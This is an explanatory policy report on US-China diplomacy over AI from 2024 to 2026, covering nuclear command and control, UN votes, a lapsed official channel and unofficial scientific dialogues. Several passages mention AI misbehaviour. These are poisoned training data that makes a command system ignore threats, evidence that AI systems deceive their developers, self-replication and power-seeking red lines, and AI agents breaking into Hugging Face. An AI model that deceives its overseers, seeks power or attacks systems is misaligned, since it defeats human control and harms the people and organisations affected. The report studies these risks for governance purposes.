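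A government would have to open its whole command system to prove that no automatic path to a launch exists, and doing so would expose faults an enemy could exploit. Mennesson and Harjani note that states design these systems to be isolated and opaque. They also warn that someone who corrupted a program's training data could train it to ignore specific threats, and the damage might go unnoticed until a crisis. An inspector familiar with the data would know how to do this. Pakistan said at the United Nations that nuclear-armed states run their command systems differently and disclose different amounts about them. A common inspection standard would have to accommodate those differences.

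Even with complete access, an inspector would still have to judge whether the person at the console was exercising control or merely approving whatever appeared on the screen. One possible test is to plant false recommendations during exercises and count how many the officers reject. Rejecting 18 of 20 would show that their judgement clearly mattered, while accepting all 20 would suggest their presence was a formality. A government could usefully run this test on its own staff, but it would be unlikely to share the results with a rival because they would show which deceptions work.

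Openness about policy is more realistic than verification. The General Assembly urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control and to report them voluntarily to international forums, without prejudice to national security. Foreign analysts could compare the published policies with what they learn about exercises and equipment, so a government that changed its practice would run a greater risk of exposure. Such measures could make the Lima statement more credible, but they would fall well short of verification because published policies cannot prove what happens inside a command centre.

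### What the two governments have said since

American statements after Lima went further than the sentence requires. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered at the United Nations on 31 October 2025 on behalf of France, Britain and the United States, reiterated their "long-standing commitment" to the broader formula of 2022. Together with a similar pledge by US Strategic Command in 2025, this shows that the broader policy survived the change of president. But because that policy was older than Lima, and the three governments did not mention Lima when they restated it, their words are poor evidence that the Lima statement influenced Washington.

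Chinese officials addressed military AI more broadly. In October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a statement warning of the "huge risks" of military AI and calling on countries to show restraint. In November, the ministry released a government white paper on arms control that set out China's position on the security governance of AI, outer space and cyberspace. In June 2026, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an "irreversible trend" and said that its responsible use had important implications for common security, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

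These positions are consistent with the Lima clause on prudent and responsible military AI. But a general appeal for restraint gives foreign analysts little to check against how China runs its warning and command systems.

### The 2025 vote at the United Nations

The General Assembly resolution tested both governments more directly, because it quoted their statement and called for more. Mexico had drafted it cautiously. Its delegate said the resolution would create no new mechanism and have no budgetary implications, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript. The Assembly's resolutions on such matters do not bind states.

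It was still much broader than the Lima statement. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, not just the decision to use the weapons. It also urged nuclear-armed states to affirm that systems containing AI would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. That phrase might cover the ranking program described above if the program presented a leader with a launch option that no one had requested.

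The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025. The United States voted against it, China abstained, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records two other votes on military AI that day.

| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command and control | 118–9–44 | Against | Abstained |
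| AI in the military domain | 167–5–5 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained |

States objected to the text in the nuclear vote for reasons other than opposition to human control. The United States, Britain and France complained that it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and they restated their own pledge in the same paragraph. Japan, an American ally without nuclear weapons, abstained because of how the text balanced risks and opportunities. Russia argued that the nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves first. According to Mennesson and Harjani, China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers.

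Some supporters also criticized the text. Switzerland said it neglected the specifics of human control over nuclear weapons. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in search of agreement, only for the nuclear-armed states to "turn their back".

Both governments thus declined to let a majority of non-nuclear states widen a principle that Washington and Beijing had affirmed in their own words. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, describes the resolution as a cautious step held back by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

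The vote on AI in the military domain shows a clearer change in American policy, since the United States opposed the resolution after supporting a similar one in 2024 under Biden. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the American delegation now feared a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution urged countries to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI and arranged three days of informal discussion in 2026. The United States could oppose it and still develop military AI prudently, as the presidents recommended in Lima, but it had become less willing to discuss with other countries what prudence means.

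### The 2026 summit in Spain

The third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain took place in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. Neither the United States nor China endorsed its closing document, Pathways to Action. RSIS (2026) counted 40 endorsements, compared with more than 60 for the Seoul summit's document. *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, summarises a Beijing Daily report that gives a lower figure, 35 of the 85 countries present.

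China's refusal continued its position in Seoul, though its delegate still promised more communication and practical cooperation with all countries on military AI. The United States reversed its position, having endorsed the Seoul document. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that several participants said strained relations between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Doubts about rules for AI therefore don't fully explain the low number of signatories.

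RSIS considers it unclear whether there will be a fourth summit. The General Assembly put AI in nuclear command and control on the agenda of its 2026 session, but after the 2025 vote, Washington and Beijing seem more likely to agree on a definition of human control in talks with each other.

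## The gap in official AI talks, January 2025 to August 2026

The Geneva talks had been idle for eight months when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, though neither government ever announced that they were over. In May 2024, RSIS had warned that a new Trump administration might suspend AI talks with China altogether, but when he took office the two governments had not announced a second round. The American offices that would have had to arrange one then lost their staff. The two presidents agreed to restart the talks nearly sixteen months after Trump's return, and they gave the work to different people.

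### The offices behind the Geneva talks

Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation to Geneva with Seth Center of the State Department, left the National Security Council in 2025 and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. His departure was ordinary, since senior White House staff usually leave with their president.

His successor, David Feith, was the council's senior director for technology and national security until early April 2025, when Trump dismissed him and several colleagues. *Trump purges several national security advisers* (Camino Gonzalez, 2025) cites American reports that the firings followed a meeting between Trump and the far-right activist Laura Loomer. In May, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser, cut the council's staff heavily.

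In July, the State Department also fired all five civil servants in the technology envoy's office, three people told the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. The office, which Center had headed, coordinated American diplomacy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Some career diplomats remained there, unsure of their future. A spokesperson said that many of the offices the department planned to close had outlived their purpose or duplicated others. The department was also creating a Bureau of Emerging Threats, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had expected to build on the envoy's work, so part of the office's role continued, at least formally.

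The administration appears to have neglected the Geneva track in 2025 rather than decided to stop talking to China about AI. It removed these people in a purge and a reorganisation that had other causes, and for more than a year it gave nobody else the job.

### Rival programmes for AI

The new administration also had little enthusiasm for AI safety. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian states. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, which China signed.

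On 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which treats AI as a race that the United States must win. It calls for fewer rules, more data centres, tighter export controls, exports of American technology to allies, and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. It proposes no talks with Beijing. But the administration had not dismissed extreme risks, as the plan also gives a Commerce Department centre the job of testing frontier models (the most capable at the time) for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

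Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan gives the United Nations a central role, promises help to developing countries and calls for shared work on assessing AI's risks. Xi promoted the organisation at an Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that autumn and said it could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". According to Dawn, Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai, while the United States rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies.

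The two programmes disagreed about where countries should discuss AI, but a government that refuses to negotiate in large international bodies can still talk to one rival at a time. The American plan left that possibility open, although it assigned nobody to pursue it. China's plan favoured a setting in which the United States would be one of many participants. This gave Beijing an alternative to bilateral talks, but Beijing could not learn from it how the United States intended to handle its own most powerful models. Both governments also said they wanted better testing of AI systems, so they had at least one technical subject in common.

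### Busan, October 2025

Trump and Xi met in Busan on 30 October 2025, for the first time since Trump's return to office, and agreed to roll back some of their trade and technology controls for one year. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi named AI as a promising field for cooperation, along with fighting telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. But there is no public sign that either president brought up dangerous models, the Lima statement or a second Geneva round.

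Busan mattered for AI mainly because of the officials who had prepared the truce, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. They had been negotiating over trade all year, and their September meeting was the fourth major one of 2025 between the countries' top economic officials, according to Outlook India's *Top US, Chinese Officials To Discuss TikTok And Trade In Madrid*. No comparable channel existed for AI, so the subject went to them when it returned to the agenda in 2026.

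### What the two sides proposed before the Beijing summit

On 6 May 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks and might put them on the agenda of Trump's visit to Beijing the following week. Bessent was leading for the United States, and China had not yet named a counterpart, according to Reuters' *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*. According to the Journal's account, as relayed in The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, the planned meetings would be regular and cover AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. The two governments were also discussing a hotline.

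The public push came from Washington. American officials told Reuters on 10 May that the summit's subjects would include AI and nuclear weapons (Hunnicutt and Bose, 2026). China's foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in touch about the visit. Fudan University took this as a hint that diplomats were working on AI, but that reading seems generous because the ministry had declined to comment.

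The most likely reason for the change in Washington is what the newest models could do. Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software security flaws that experts had missed for decades, as Singer (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* on the eve of the summit. Bessent had warned that criminals or hostile states could use AI to attack American banks on a large scale. Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expected Chinese models to pose comparable risks soon.

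### The summit and its readouts

The presidents met on 14 and 15 May. The first news about AI came on the opening day, when Bessent told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking". He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

Trump was vaguer, saying on the flight home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). When a reporter asked what kind, he answered "the standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". Asked whether that meant biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he said "Could be, yeah." In the same conversation, he said the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips had not come up, and moments later said it had. His recollection is therefore weak evidence of what the two men settled.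 The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* noted that they had signed nothing.

The first written accounts do not mention AI. The Chinese readout of 14 May, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), lists trade, health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement among the areas where the two countries should cooperate more. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), published on 17 May, covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths, and announces a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. It is detailed enough that it could have included a new dialogue on AI. Perhaps the two sides had not agreed on wording, or the White House did not count the talks among its achievements.

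Beijing confirmed the agreement on 19 May, in answer to a question from the state broadcaster CCTV. Spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue on AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026, English text). Two days later, Trump told reporters that he had discussed AI safeguards with Xi. *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi* (Guldogan, 2026) reports that the part of the discussion Trump recounted was Xi's acknowledgement of how well the United States was doing.

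Bessent and Guo described different things. Bessent described a protocol on best practices, which is a set of rules, and wanted to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Guo described a dialogue, a series of meetings that may never produce any rules. He said the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance" of AI, which puts its benefits first. Unlike in Lima, the two governments published no shared wording.

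Guo said the presidents had agreed to "launch" a dialogue. In 2024, both governments had treated Geneva as the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue, which a second meeting would have continued. By agreeing to launch a dialogue instead, the presidents in effect replaced the Geneva track without saying so.

The Lima statement seems to have played no part in the summit. Trump said he had raised nuclear weapons, but he spoke of "denuclearization", meaning arsenal cuts that would also involve Russia, and named no Chinese commitment. Neither the Chinese readout of 14 May nor the White House fact sheet repeats the Lima sentence on human control. The two governments could easily have reaffirmed it at a summit with both AI and nuclear weapons on the agenda, though omitting it does not withdraw it.

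### From diplomats to finance officials

Bessent was organising the summit for the American side, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. Shortly before it opened, Bessent met He in South Korea to prepare for it. Daily Sabah's *Top US, Chinese officials hold talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* lists China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, among those present. Liao was also the official Beijing had so far involved in planning the AI talks. AI thus joined the agenda of a functioning trade channel when the offices that had handled it in 2024 were depleted. Bessent had his own reason to take on AI, because he was worried about banks, but convenience probably mattered more.

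The change was less complete on the Chinese side, where the foreign ministry had led the delegation in 2024. He Lifeng attended the summit talks of 14 May 2026, but so did Foreign Minister Wang Yi, who had negotiated the Lima statement with Jake Sullivan. In early September, a source in Reuters' *US, China may discuss AI safety in September ahead of Trump-Xi summit* still described He Lifeng only as a possible leader of the Chinese delegation. The alternative was Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership who coordinates technology and semiconductor policy.

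The new arrangement raised the rank of the talks. A treasury secretary and a vice premier can take questions straight to their presidents, while the mid-level officials at Geneva had to go through their superiors. The change may not have addressed the complaints about Geneva, which were mostly about expertise. Rush Doshi, a former American official whom The Decoder describes as the lead negotiator at the time, says Beijing limited the talks by sending its foreign ministry rather than a technical agency. Singer says American technical experts wanted to discuss extreme risks, while Chinese foreign policy specialists wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

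Both accounts come from Americans, and they simplify. China's delegation also included its science and industry ministries, and two policy officials led the American one. Still, if the problem was the wrong expertise, bringing in finance ministries is an odd way to fix it. It would be better to include Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Yin Hejun, China's science minister, both of whom Reuters' source named as possible participants.

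The subject of the Lima statement has no obvious place in this channel. Bessent and He have no role in running nuclear forces, and the purpose Bessent announced concerned criminals and terrorists, not the two countries' own command systems. The same officials also negotiate tariffs, so a trade dispute could now interrupt the AI talks more easily.

### The case for talks in summer 2026

In May, Bessent said the talks would aim at "halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. That window closed by 26 July at the latest. By then, the talks had slipped to September, according to five people who spoke to Reuters for *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*. They would be the first official AI talks of Trump's presidency. Beijing had said nothing more in public since confirming the agreement. One of the sources expected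 Chinese authorities to take another month to decide which ministries would take part, which accounts for at least some of the delay.

Keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals would weigh more heavily on China than on the United States, although it looks like a shared goal that limits neither government. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a developer cannot take one back from a criminal who already has a copy. The American company Anthropic, by contrast, had kept Mythos from the general public. If Washington took non-proliferation literally, it would be asking Chinese companies to change their business while American companies carried on as before.

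Analysts told Reuters that China wanted to discuss Mythos, how the United States would control the release of later models, and whether it would restrict the use of Chinese open-weight models. The US government had little to present on release controls because it was still discussing voluntary standards with American companies. The two governments still had some room for agreement, because Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to China's most powerful models.

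One of Reuters' sources said China wanted technical discussions, not political ones. If so, the two governments had partly switched roles since Geneva, where, according to Singer, the Americans brought the technical agenda. Seeking technical discussions may also have been China's way of asking for information about Mythos.

Bessent said talks were possible "because we are in the lead", and doubted that China would be having the same conversation if it were as far ahead. But that lead cannot explain the timing of the talks, because the United States also considered itself ahead in 2024, when the Geneva talks achieved little, and in 2025, when it held no AI talks with China. It may have made the talks easier to defend in Washington.

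Singer's explanation fits the dates better. He argues that China had begun to take extreme risks seriously, and he cites tests by the Shanghai AI Lab. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the lab's results similar to his company's. If both sides run such tests, they can compare methods. Singer suggested starting with "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the fault. Under his proposal, each side would withhold the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data and any specialist biological knowledge. He would reject any trade of chips for safety promises.

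The United States widened its aims over the summer. In July, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face, an attack that no government, criminal or terrorist had ordered. By early September, according to one of Reuters' sources, Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI, and had suggested that American and Chinese laboratories police themselves and share information to prevent such attacks. In July, Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, had expected only a first meeting at which the two sides might agree on what counts as a frontier model.

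## Unofficial US-China meetings on AI and whether they outlast official ones

American and Chinese officials held no dedicated talks on AI between the Geneva meeting of May 2024 and the end of August 2026, but experts from the two countries kept meeting. They met at least six times between January 2025, when Trump returned to office, and June 2026. Unofficial talks have so far outlasted official ones, but the record is short, and experts can meet for years without changing what either government does. An earlier US-China series on nuclear weapons ran for fifteen years and never led to the official talks its American sponsors wanted.

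### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

One of the oldest series of unofficial US-China meetings on AI began in October 2019. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, runs it with the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to the South China Morning Post, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister for foreign affairs, led it with John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. The two teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a CISS essay collection.

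The teams discuss AI in national security, and they found some common ground before their governments first held talks on AI. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the Geneva meeting, says both teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should respect the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. The teams also agreed that such weapons need appropriate human oversight or control, and that humans must keep control of "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". Members of both delegations have since written about rules for military AI, including Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*.

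Much of the remaining work concerns vocabulary. At their ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed six terms, among them "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". Each team set out how its own government's agencies define a term, so that readers could compare the two, and did not try to write common definitions. At the twelfth round, also in Munich, in February 2025, the teams exchanged 20 terms about AI risk and defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its online glossary (Brookings, 2024) in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

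The nine definitions from Munich are useful because misunderstood words can hold up talks for years. In the earlier series of nuclear talks, Chinese participants objected to the word "deterrence", which to them suggested blackmail, and looked alarmed when Americans spoke of strengthening it. Santoro and Gromoll, two American participants, estimate in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020) that the two sides needed four or five years to agree on what such basic concepts meant. The Lima statement leaves "human control" undefined, so officials could use similar help with defining terms.

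### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists worried about extreme risks from AI hold their own series of meetings. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Oxfordshire, England, in October 2023, together with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Turing Award is the highest prize in computing. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) names FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, as the organiser. The Western participants come from several countries, so the series is not strictly bilateral.

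At the first meeting, Bengio called on developers to show that their approach is safe before training and deploying a system. Russell said that developers who could not do so "cannot build or deploy their systems", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, participants turned this demand into five "red lines", which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). AI systems should be unable to replicate or upgrade themselves unless people have expressly agreed to it and helped. None should unduly increase its own power, or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. None should be able to independently carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. None should be able to consistently mislead its designers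 or regulators about whether it might cross any of the other lines.

The rule against deception protects the tests that the other rules depend on, because a model that can fool its examiners could break any of those rules unnoticed. But the rules use words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious", so somebody else has to decide what counts as a violation.

The Beijing statement also asked governments to register the most powerful models and training runs, and asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Its boldest request was to make access to global markets depend on whether a country's AI rules pass an international audit. The United States and China would both have to let outsiders judge their laws, and companies from a country that failed could lose export markets.

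Six months later, in Venice, the scientists turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing, while developers of more capable models would have to present a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the design is safe. The statement also asks governments to agree on incident reporting and emergency plans, and to pay for research into how to check one another's claims without exposing secrets.

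The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai in July 2025, with the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab among the hosts. Its statement called on governments and researchers to keep advanced systems under human control and ensure their "alignment", meaning that they act on human values. It also cited evidence that existing systems deceive their developers, according to Gu's (2025) Chinese-language report for the news site Huanqiu. Gelonghui's *WAIC 2025* (2025) reports more than 20 signatories. The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, produced a declaration on the potential loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

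### Company staff, Singapore and Chinese safety groups

Employees of AI companies have also met Chinese experts, with less publicity. In January 2024, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had taken part in two meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, they sent scientists and policy experts, and governments knew about the meetings. Firstpost (2024) reports that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. According to DailyAI, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, and Google DeepMind was briefed but did not take part. American developers were therefore talking mainly to Chinese academics and policy experts.

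Singapore has served as a third-country venue. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic attended a conference there in 2025 with representatives of 11 countries, including the United States and China, according to Euronews (2025). The participants listed research priorities for assessing AI systems, making them trustworthy and keeping them under control. Max Tegmark, a physicist who contributed to the list, said the Paris summit that February had wrongly suggested "that people don't agree about AI safety". Singapore held a second conference in May 2026. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026) names researchers from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei, which is under American export restrictions.

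Two Chinese organisations help foreigners follow the domestic debate. Concordia AI, an AI safety group in Beijing, publishes an English newsletter summarising what Chinese officials and experts say about AI risk. China's AI safety association, CnAISDA, brings together some of the country's leading scientists in the field. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists CnAISDA among the encouraging signs. MIRI, an American research institute, has reason to look for such signs because it wants an international halt to the most advanced AI.

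There seems to be no reliable published count of all these dialogues. Some are private, and Santoro and Gromoll observe that experts often disagree about what counts as Track 2 or Track 1.5.

### Why unofficial talks might last longer

Before an official meeting, two governments have to agree on its agenda and level of seniority, and each has to choose its representatives. In the summer of 2026, Beijing's choice of ministries helped delay the official AI talks. An unofficial meeting needs only two willing institutions, some money and permission to travel.

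Unofficial talks also carry less risk for politicians. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about what such talks produce. He compares them to a United Nations expert group on cybersecurity he once served on, whose members worked out common positions that governments could then adopt in part or reject. A president who sends a delegation to meet a rival may have to explain at home what he got in return, while think tanks rarely face that question.

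Unofficial meetings can also keep the same people involved for longer. The American offices behind the Geneva talks lost their staff in 2025, while Edelman and Ryan Hass, who heads the China centre at Brookings, could draw on seven years of the same dialogue. This matters because trust takes time. In the nuclear series, Santoro and Gromoll found that Chinese participants needed roughly three to five years before they would speak openly about policy debates in Beijing, which is longer than most political appointees stay in one post.

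Scientists also have the advantage of being able to check one another's claims by experiment, which diplomats cannot do with assurances about a government's intentions. If a laboratory reports that a model deceived its testers, a laboratory in the other country can run a similar test on a different model.

These are good reasons to expect unofficial talks to continue when governments ignore them, but weaker ones when a government wants to stop them, since it can refuse visas, cut off funding or tell its citizens not to attend.

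### What continued in 2025 and 2026

The Brookings-Tsinghua teams held their twelfth round in Munich less than four weeks after Trump's inauguration, and two more by June 2026. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, writes that such dialogues "continued quietly" and covered loss of control, cyber threats, biological risks and confidence-building measures. But the Brookings-Tsinghua teams met less often, with three rounds in the year to February 2025 and only two in the following sixteen months. The IDAIS scientists also met less often. Their first three meetings took place within a year, but ten months passed between Venice and Shanghai.

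It is unclear what happened to the Geneva meetings with company staff after 2023. When a private series runs out of money or goodwill, its organizers rarely announce that it has ended, so the public record probably makes such talks look more durable than they are.

It was also easy for the unofficial meetings to outlast the official talks, which had been held only once and lapsed in 2025 mainly because Washington neglected them. That neglect did little harm to meetings that Washington was not organising. From October 2025, the two governments were also observing a trade truce. Neither government has yet set out to stop the unofficial AI dialogues, so it is unclear how they would fare if one did. The nuclear dialogue came closer to facing such an attempt.

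### Pugwash and the nuclear dialogues with China

Advocates of scientific diplomacy usually cite the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits Pugwash with a role in nuclear treaties and presents the IDAIS as its successor. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, has also helped fund the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, so the magazine is not a neutral source.

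Pugwash has lasted. In December 2019, 62 years after its first conference, it helped to organise a workshop in Shanghai on nuclear relations between the United States and China, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Sino-U.S. Nuclear Strategic Relationship and International Security* (2019). Its influence on treaties is harder to judge, because American and Soviet officials were also negotiating for much of the Cold War and had their own reasons to want limits. The scientists may even have depended on those official negotiations to put their ideas to use.

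The United States and China held no such negotiations, so from 2004 the US Department of Defense paid for Track 1.5 meetings on nuclear weapons. The think tank Pacific Forum organised them for most of that time. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), a collection of essays by American and Chinese participants, counts 22 meetings up to 2019, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. They cost the department about $5 million, or roughly $230,000 each.

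Attendance in Beijing rose from 29 people in 2004 to more than 80. Officers of the force that operates China's nuclear missiles began to attend in 2009. At first they sat along the back wall and rarely spoke, but later they took seats at the table and presented papers. Meeting these officers was among the main benefits for the Americans, who had few other chances to do so.

The series also provides the best direct evidence that unofficial talks are more durable than official ones. In April 2008, the two defence ministries held an official seminar on nuclear issues at the Pentagon and agreed to hold another. Later that year, China suspended military exchanges over an American arms sale to Taiwan, and the ministries never resumed the talks. Such sales also angered Chinese participants in the Track 1.5 series, which covered the same subject, but those meetings usually went ahead without much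 delay.

The meetings lasted until relations became much worse. In 2018, the Chinese hosts postponed the Beijing meeting, citing new American sanctions on the Chinese military's procurement department and its head. Pacific Forum's *11th US-China Strategic Dialogue* (2019) records that the final session took place on Maui in June 2019, with no officers from China's missile force. After China failed to schedule another meeting in Beijing by March 2020, the Pentagon ended its support.

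Both governments had a part in ending the series. It ended because the Pentagon withdrew its funding, after senior Chinese participants had stopped coming and while Beijing still refused to hold official talks. The Pentagon gave up on the series for those two reasons. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general who contributed to *Taking Stock*, adds that visas had become harder to get and that several Chinese participants were harassed at American airports.

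*Taking Stock* makes it possible to compare five nuclear channels between the two countries.

| Channel | Main backers | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' dialogue on arms control | US National Academies and a Chinese scientists' group | From 1988 | Still running in 2020 |
| Exchanges between nuclear laboratories | The two countries' national laboratories | 1996–1998 | Washington stopped them after allegations of spying |
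| Arms control conference in Monterey | US State Department | 1998–2016 | Ended after 18 years |
| Beijing and Hawaii dialogues | US Department of Defense | 2004–2019 | Lost Chinese participation, then American funding |
| Defence ministries' seminar | The two ministries | 2008 | Met once |

Academic bodies ran the scientists' dialogue, which outlived the other four. This suggests that a channel's survival depends less on whether it is labeled Track 1.5 or Track 2 than on whether a single ministry can end it. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, however, and scientific academies also have government ties. Some participants in the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues also found other ways to talk. American and Chinese academics met in Beijing in the autumn of 2019, while the Pentagon was still waiting for China to reschedule.

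### Money, visas and ties to the state

Private money protects the AI dialogues from part of what happened to the nuclear series. Two philanthropic organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have funded the Brookings-Tsinghua meetings, so no US government department can end them by cancelling a contract. But foundations can also lose interest. Hass says the dialogue has gone through several meetings in a row without apparent progress before suddenly becoming more productive. A donor who judged it after two or three poor rounds might stop funding it too soon.

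Meeting in third countries helps with visas. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams have done this, and in May 2024 DefenseScoop (2024) reported on a meeting of American and Chinese AI experts in Thailand just after the official talks in Geneva. Video calls work less well. Brookings says its dialogue continued through the pandemic, but *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) reports only a few online meetings on nuclear issues.

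Security laws pose a risk even if a meeting is moved to another country. China's Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security as well as state secrets. A Chinese scientist who describes a model's weaknesses to foreigners may not know in advance whether the law applies. The law has not stopped the scientists from meeting so far, since the IDAIS met in Beijing and Shanghai after the revision, but it may have affected what they were willing to say. Yao also mentions new security restrictions on Chinese visitors who were admitted to the United States.

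Many Chinese participants are not independent of the state, as critics object. Pacific Forum's two Chinese partners had links to the military and the foreign ministry, and Tsinghua is a state university. Americans at these meetings often have government connections too. Colin Kahl, who opened a public event of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue in January 2025 (Brookings transcript, 2025), had been Biden's under secretary of defense for policy. Such links are part of the talks' value, because a scholar needs access to officials to pass on what he has learned. The links did not prevent all candour, since from the late 2000s Chinese participants in the nuclear dialogue regularly disagreed with one another in front of the Americans.

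But participants with official connections may still be wrong about their own government, or unable to say what they know. Chinese experts assured the Americans that Beijing would not seek nuclear parity and that fears of a rapid build-up were unfounded. During the pandemic, evidence emerged of what Santoro calls a "crash nuclear build-up", including more than 100 new missile silos. A build-up is not parity, and the experts may have been sincere. Even so, an American who relied on their assurances would have underestimated the growth of China's arsenal.

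Tsinghua's central position creates another weakness. Its staff run the Chinese half of the Brookings dialogue, helped to found the IDAIS and took part in the 2023 meetings with company staff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three such series has a 20% chance of ending in a given year for reasons of its own, such as a lost grant. The chance that all three end in the same year is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 1 in 125. Now add a 5% chance that Beijing tells its universities to stop holding such meetings. The chance of losing all three becomes

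0.05 + (0.95 × 0.008), or about 1 in 17.

Starting more series does little to reduce that risk if they all depend on the same university.

### Whether governments listened

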